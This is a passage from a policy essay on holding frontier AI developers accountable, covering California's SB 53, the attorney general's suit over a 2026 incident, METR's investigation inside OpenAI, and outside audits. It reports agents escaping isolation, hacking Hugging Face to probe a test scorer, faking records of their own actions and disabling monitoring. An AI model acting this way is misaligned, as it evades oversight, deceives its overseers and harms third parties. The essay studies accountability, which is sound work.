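The state would have to count 200 violations before the expected fine matched the cost of waiting. The count would depend largely on whether a court treated a release without the required safeguards as one violation or as a new one every day. The publicity and the risk of a court order may worry a developer more than the fine.

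The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not said whether he took up the complaint. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including the new ones on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office was also setting up an AI oversight programme to build its own expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian account of a Reuters interview with Bonta. In May another group, EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to Bonta asking him to investigate OpenAI, ArcaMax reported.

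Public complaints about Chinese factories worked partly because each factory had a numerical limit and a sensor that showed when the factory exceeded it. Officials did not have to interpret a phrase like "in conjunction with". A watchdog's complaints would probably succeed more often if an AI developer's framework set a numerical threshold and named the safeguard required at that threshold.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

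In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta then acted much faster. He opened a formal investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He is suing under public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the public, and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues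 OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), which could cost the company far more than $1m.

None of these three accounts mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also refers to cybersecurity incidents and not to the February complaint. Bonta's office may have looked into that complaint privately, but its public case arose from the attack.

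SB 53 was of limited use against the attack itself. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under the law's definition, as summarised by Steptoe, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A hack that steals credentials and injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition.

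OpenAI says Bonta is singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), his complaint describes the company's response to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has ruled on this allegation, but if it is true, even an official with subpoena power struggled to learn much more than a watchdog could read online.

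A later disclosure suggests that the Midas Project's February complaint concerned an important requirement. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Safeguards against misbehaviour are meant to prevent this. The disclosure doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex needed those safeguards in February, since OpenAI released more capable models between February and October.

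### Reactions to complaints and reactions to incidents

Other officials also acted after the attack. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. The table separates responses to a watchdog's complaint from responses to incidents.

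| Who acted | What they did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, February 2026 | Declined to confirm or deny an investigation | The Midas Project's complaint |
| California's attorney general, September to November 2026 | Investigated, subpoenaed and sued OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| Coalition of 15 states | Demanded transparency from OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack |
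| Bipartisan coalition of attorneys general | Urged Congress to regulate large AI models | Incidents at several developers and warnings from insiders |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*. Reuters calls it the first official US enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside set limits. That focus suggests that incidents mattered more than complaints about safety frameworks, but it doesn't establish what prompted the inquiry.

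Johnson reports that evaluation non-profits such as METR have also testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic both support the pending bill.

Officials understandably respond more to incidents. An attack has a victim, and a prosecutor can explain it to a judge without first settling what a framework means. But watchdogs may contribute to such cases indirectly. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. Both arguments are easier to make against a company whose critics had already said publicly that its safeguards fell short of its promises.

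California also had a financial reason to hold back. AI companies there attracted $366bn of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Chinese environmental bureaus were lenient with important local employers until the public got angry, and the contrast between February and November in California looks somewhat similar. One sequence of events cannot establish that money was the reason, and the February complaint was also a weaker case.

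Bonta has had more influence over OpenAI when the company needed something from him, as in 2025, when it had to satisfy his office before it could restructure its business. After a year-and-a-half investigation, he obtained concessions intended to make the company put safety first, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). He obtained them without a fine, but he can't apply the same pressure whenever OpenAI releases a model.

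### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. It had lobbied against the law the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company asked for the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

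These proposals cover much of the February dispute, which was about what a developer must do to control a model before the public can use it. OpenAI made them six months after the complaint but only one month after the attack, so the attack is a much more likely cause. If OpenAI had made them in March, they would have been good evidence that a watchdog had changed a developer's position.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expensive monitoring rules could protect established developers by making it harder for new ones to compete. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb such costs but early-stage ones often could not. However, unless California lowered the revenue threshold for SB 53's framework rules, the new duties would fall mainly on OpenAI and its largest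 rivals. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

Newsom has signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Investors, customers, insurers and staff

The investment figures show that watchdogs have not frightened investors away. Two companies that had both attracted public criticism over safety raised about $183bn, half of the $366bn total. Some investors may have asked harder questions in private, but a developer that can raise this much money has little reason to fear losing a few of them.

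A stock market listing could change this. ArcaMax reported in May that the collapse of a lawsuit by Elon Musk had made it easier for OpenAI to offer shares to the public. Companies that do so in the United States must describe their main risks in SEC filings, which analysts and short sellers have a financial reason to check for omissions. A lawsuit by the state of California would be hard to leave out of those filings, but a watchdog's complaint might never appear in them if no regulator has taken it up.

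Business customers could refuse to buy from a developer that breaks its framework, and insurers could charge it more or exclude the risk. This pressure is hard to observe from outside, because companies rarely publish their reasons for choosing a supplier and insurers keep most contract terms private. A bank that uses a model to write software also has different concerns from the Midas Project, because it needs to know whether the model will damage the bank's own systems. Safeguards on the model's use inside OpenAI mainly protect other people, so the bank has less reason to pay for them.

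Employees are more useful to watchdogs as sources than as an audience. They exposed more large American corporate frauds than any outside party or other group, and a developer's employees know whether a safeguard exists and how the colleagues who wrote a promise understood it at the time. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress cited warnings from insiders as well as the incidents. SB 53 lets covered employees sue if they suffer retaliation, and once they make an initial case, the developer must prove that it did not retaliate.

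### Subpoenas to critics

Watchdogs can also come under pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, which challenged the company's move away from its original non-profit structure.

Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. It demanded, among other things, his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was then supporting in the legislature. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

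OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said this raised questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk, who owns a rival developer. Encode denied that Musk funded it. A company sued by a competitor can reasonably ask whether that competitor is paying for a campaign against it. That concern explains questions about money and contacts with Musk much better than a demand for messages about a state bill.

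Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to the dispute by writing publicly that the subpoenas did not seem "great" and that he might be risking his career by commenting.

Both groups still criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months after the subpoenas. But answering a subpoena requires lawyers and takes time that a small non-profit would otherwise spend reading system cards. This history also gives both groups a grievance against OpenAI, so their interpretation of the framework deserves the same scrutiny as the company's.

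## Outside testers and auditors of AI models

A watchdog that reads a developer's documents can catch a broken promise, but it has to rely on the company's account of how a model behaves. The Midas Project, for instance, could quote OpenAI's framework but couldn't find out how long GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone. To answer such questions, outsiders must run the model or examine the company's records.

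Outside testers need access to the model, ideally without the filters that block dangerous requests, because those filters also hide what the model can do. They need enough time to watch the model attempt long tasks, and they need internal records to investigate an incident inside the company. They must also be free to publish, since a finding that only the developer sees puts no outside pressure on the developer.

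Developers already use outside testers to some extent. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its 2026 index, partly because the company works with a variety of outside testers. But the institute also complained that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### Testing models that are already on the market

Testers need the least help from a developer when its model is already public. FAR.AI, an American nonprofit, tested four leading models under identical conditions and reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that their safeguards differed greatly in strength. Groups that test public models can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but their results usually come after the release, and they can't test models that developers keep for internal use.

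Public rankings use released models too, and developers have found ways to improve their position without improving what they sell. On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranking converts the votes into scores, on a scale where

chance of winning a comparison = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 comparisons in 100.

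*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the ranking let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The main beneficiaries were Meta, Google and Amazon. These companies could benefit from luck, like a borrower who publishes only the best of several credit ratings. If ten versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 31 points, above the versions' true score.

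In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by roughly 100 points. Luck alone would produce that gain only if the random error in scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, so some of the gain may reflect real differences between versions. A company does nothing wrong by testing ten different models and releasing the best. But the researchers also entered several versions in the actual ranking and found that this could give a company an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. The ranking's operator could remove most of the luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones.

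Developers with many models in the ranking also receive more data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the finding by Singh and colleagues that the ranking showed users proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the proprietary models. Their developers could use the extra data to tune later models to the ranking. The 2026 paper adds that such votes measure how persuasive a typical user finds an answer, not how well a model performs in long tasks with serious consequences. A high rank is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when it works unsupervised for days.

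### Six days inside OpenAI

Testing OpenAI's public products could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Only OpenAI had the model and the records of its actions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, responded to the attack by calling on developers to log such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*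 (2026) describes what they found and the terms on which they worked.

The agreement limited the team to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The team could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

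OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, METR took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

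Gaps like this can hide important events. Suppose five agents did something alarming, and each had an independent 30 percent chance of being in the data. The chance that the investigators would see none of them is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent.

OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had already provided, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had produced them and believed it knew the source of six more. The fuller data changed the findings, as the team learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions. Roughly 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all the ones METR found were small tests.

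About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

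OpenAI's records were far too long for three people to read, so the team analysed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered the other 5 percent or so of the agents. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, and often accepted the attacking agents' view of their own behaviour. METR noticed no lies in the model's work but could not rule them out. Using a rival developer's model would have reduced the risk of one model covering for another, but it would have required OpenAI to send its transcripts to a competitor.

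### What METR could publish

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. They tried to agree on wording to show where OpenAI had done so. METR also stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. OpenAI limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. After several rounds of comments, METR's report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

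METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and it also disclosed that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its conclusions.

Commenters on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about how useful the investigation was. One argued that a report OpenAI could edit was not independent, and that METR's chances of investigating the next incident depended on the company's goodwill. This commenter wanted a law requiring developers to accept investigators after serious incidents and giving those investigators powers like those of the American agency that investigates plane crashes. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better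 than OpenAI's account alone.

Both views have merit. The published report is unflattering to OpenAI, and METR's doubts about the data led the company to hand over much more of it. But the limits on scope probably kept more useful information from the public than the redactions did. A customer or regulator deciding whether to trust OpenAI would want to know why its safeguards had failed and whether training was likely to produce the same behaviour again, and the agreement excluded both questions.

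### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Investigators who arrive after an attack have to reconstruct events from whatever records the company kept. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI has promised something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

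Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the design is withheld because the evaluators may also work for other developers, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when a case really requires them.

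Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was redacted. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI, and they may have taken some bargaining. CNA notes that Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

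METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. It is creating three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- At the highest, they have similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee. METR is the only one there so far.

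SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would let a second group check the first group's results, which is difficult when only one team works inside the company.

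Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the team started that METR would not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and would have no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges wrote that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to decline the audit.

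The most serious criticism is that Anthropic has power over its evaluators. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send an examiner away for writing an unwelcome report, because the examiner's authority comes from the state, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so just after a critical report would look very bad, however, and might become news.

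Social ties are harder to avoid, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked alongside those who build them. An evaluator can refuse a developer's money, as METR does, and still depend on the developer for the access it needs. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so developers don't control its budget, but it doesn't automatically get access to their internal records.

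### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring outside audits. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulation may be moving from disclosure to verification.

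The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with "appropriate redactions".

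If this law had applied to OpenAI in February, an auditor could have read the internal documents that the Midas Project never saw. The auditor would then have had to decide whether releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards was a material deviation from the framework. But OpenAI would have chosen the auditor, and could have looked for one likely to interpret ambiguous wording in OpenAI's favor.

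An auditor who wants to keep a client also has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is safe. Exposing a large corporate fraud raised an auditor's chance of losing the client by about 35 percentage points. Suppose an AI auditor earns $2m a year and would otherwise expect four more years of work. If a critical report raises its chance of losing the client by the same amount, the report costs it

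0.35 × 4 × $2m = $2.8m,

which is more than a year's fee. An unfavourable AI audit may annoy a client less than the exposure of a fraud does, so the real cost could be lower. Still, the Senate's version includes neither the random assignment nor the repeat measurements that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

The audit also covers compliance, which doesn't guarantee safety, because a developer could get a good report by perfectly following a vague framework. METR's team at Anthropic can judge the risks directly, so the two kinds of review are more useful together than alone.

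| | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Finished in August 2026 | Began in October 2026 | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Who chooses the outsider | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | The developer |
| Who pays | METR took no fee but used free model access | METR's policy is to take no fee | The developer |
| Subject | Seven questions about one incident | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Compliance with the Act |
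| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact anything not yet public | Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | The developer publishes a redacted report |

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As with SB 53, fines of that size matter little to a frontier developer. A published report listing the developer's violations might matter more, because reporters, customers and other states' attorneys general could use it.

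Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a separate, nationwide commitment, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That description could cover either a team with unrestricted access to the company or a narrow review that the company has to approve before publication.

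### What developers may keep secret

Developers have some good reasons to restrict what evaluators publish. Anthropic argues that parts of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other parts, such as details of training and computing power, are commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material but to publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions rather than the material itself. It has held a similar position since at least 2023, when it said in a comment to a US government agency that auditors must be able to protect valuable intellectual property, whose theft could threaten national security (Anthropic, 2023).

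The public loses little when an evaluator leaves out instructions for defeating a safeguard, but commercial secrets are harder to handle. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as CNA reports. In the Hugging Face investigation, details of how OpenAI had trained its research model were commercially valuable, but they were also the most likely to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

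Credit rating agencies also rely on confidential access, but investors can eventually check their ratings against actual defaults. An AI evaluator's judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely may be wrong for years without anyone finding out, so readers have more need to know what evidence the evaluator saw and what the developer withheld.

Before the Anthropic team started, METR had proposed that developers agree to private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. None of this requires a developer to publish its training methods. Anthropic's rule that an evaluator can publicly dispute a redaction also helps, but only if the evaluator is willing to displease a company whose cooperation it needs.

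Information too sensitive to publish could still go to a public official. But the Senate's version of the Illinois Act entitles even the attorney general to only a redacted copy of the audit report. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a violation would need some other legal power to see the unredacted report.

For the longer term, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the developer Anthropic, recommends that frontier developers engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It also recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. This could avoid much of the conflict of interest created by the Illinois arrangement if the money came from a common pool and someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

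Publishing the terms of an investigation takes little effort and lets outsiders judge how independent it was. The LessWrong readers who criticised METR's work at OpenAI learnt from METR's own report about the seven questions, the free model access and OpenAI's power to redact. If OpenAI had kept those terms secret, the findings would have looked more independent than they were.
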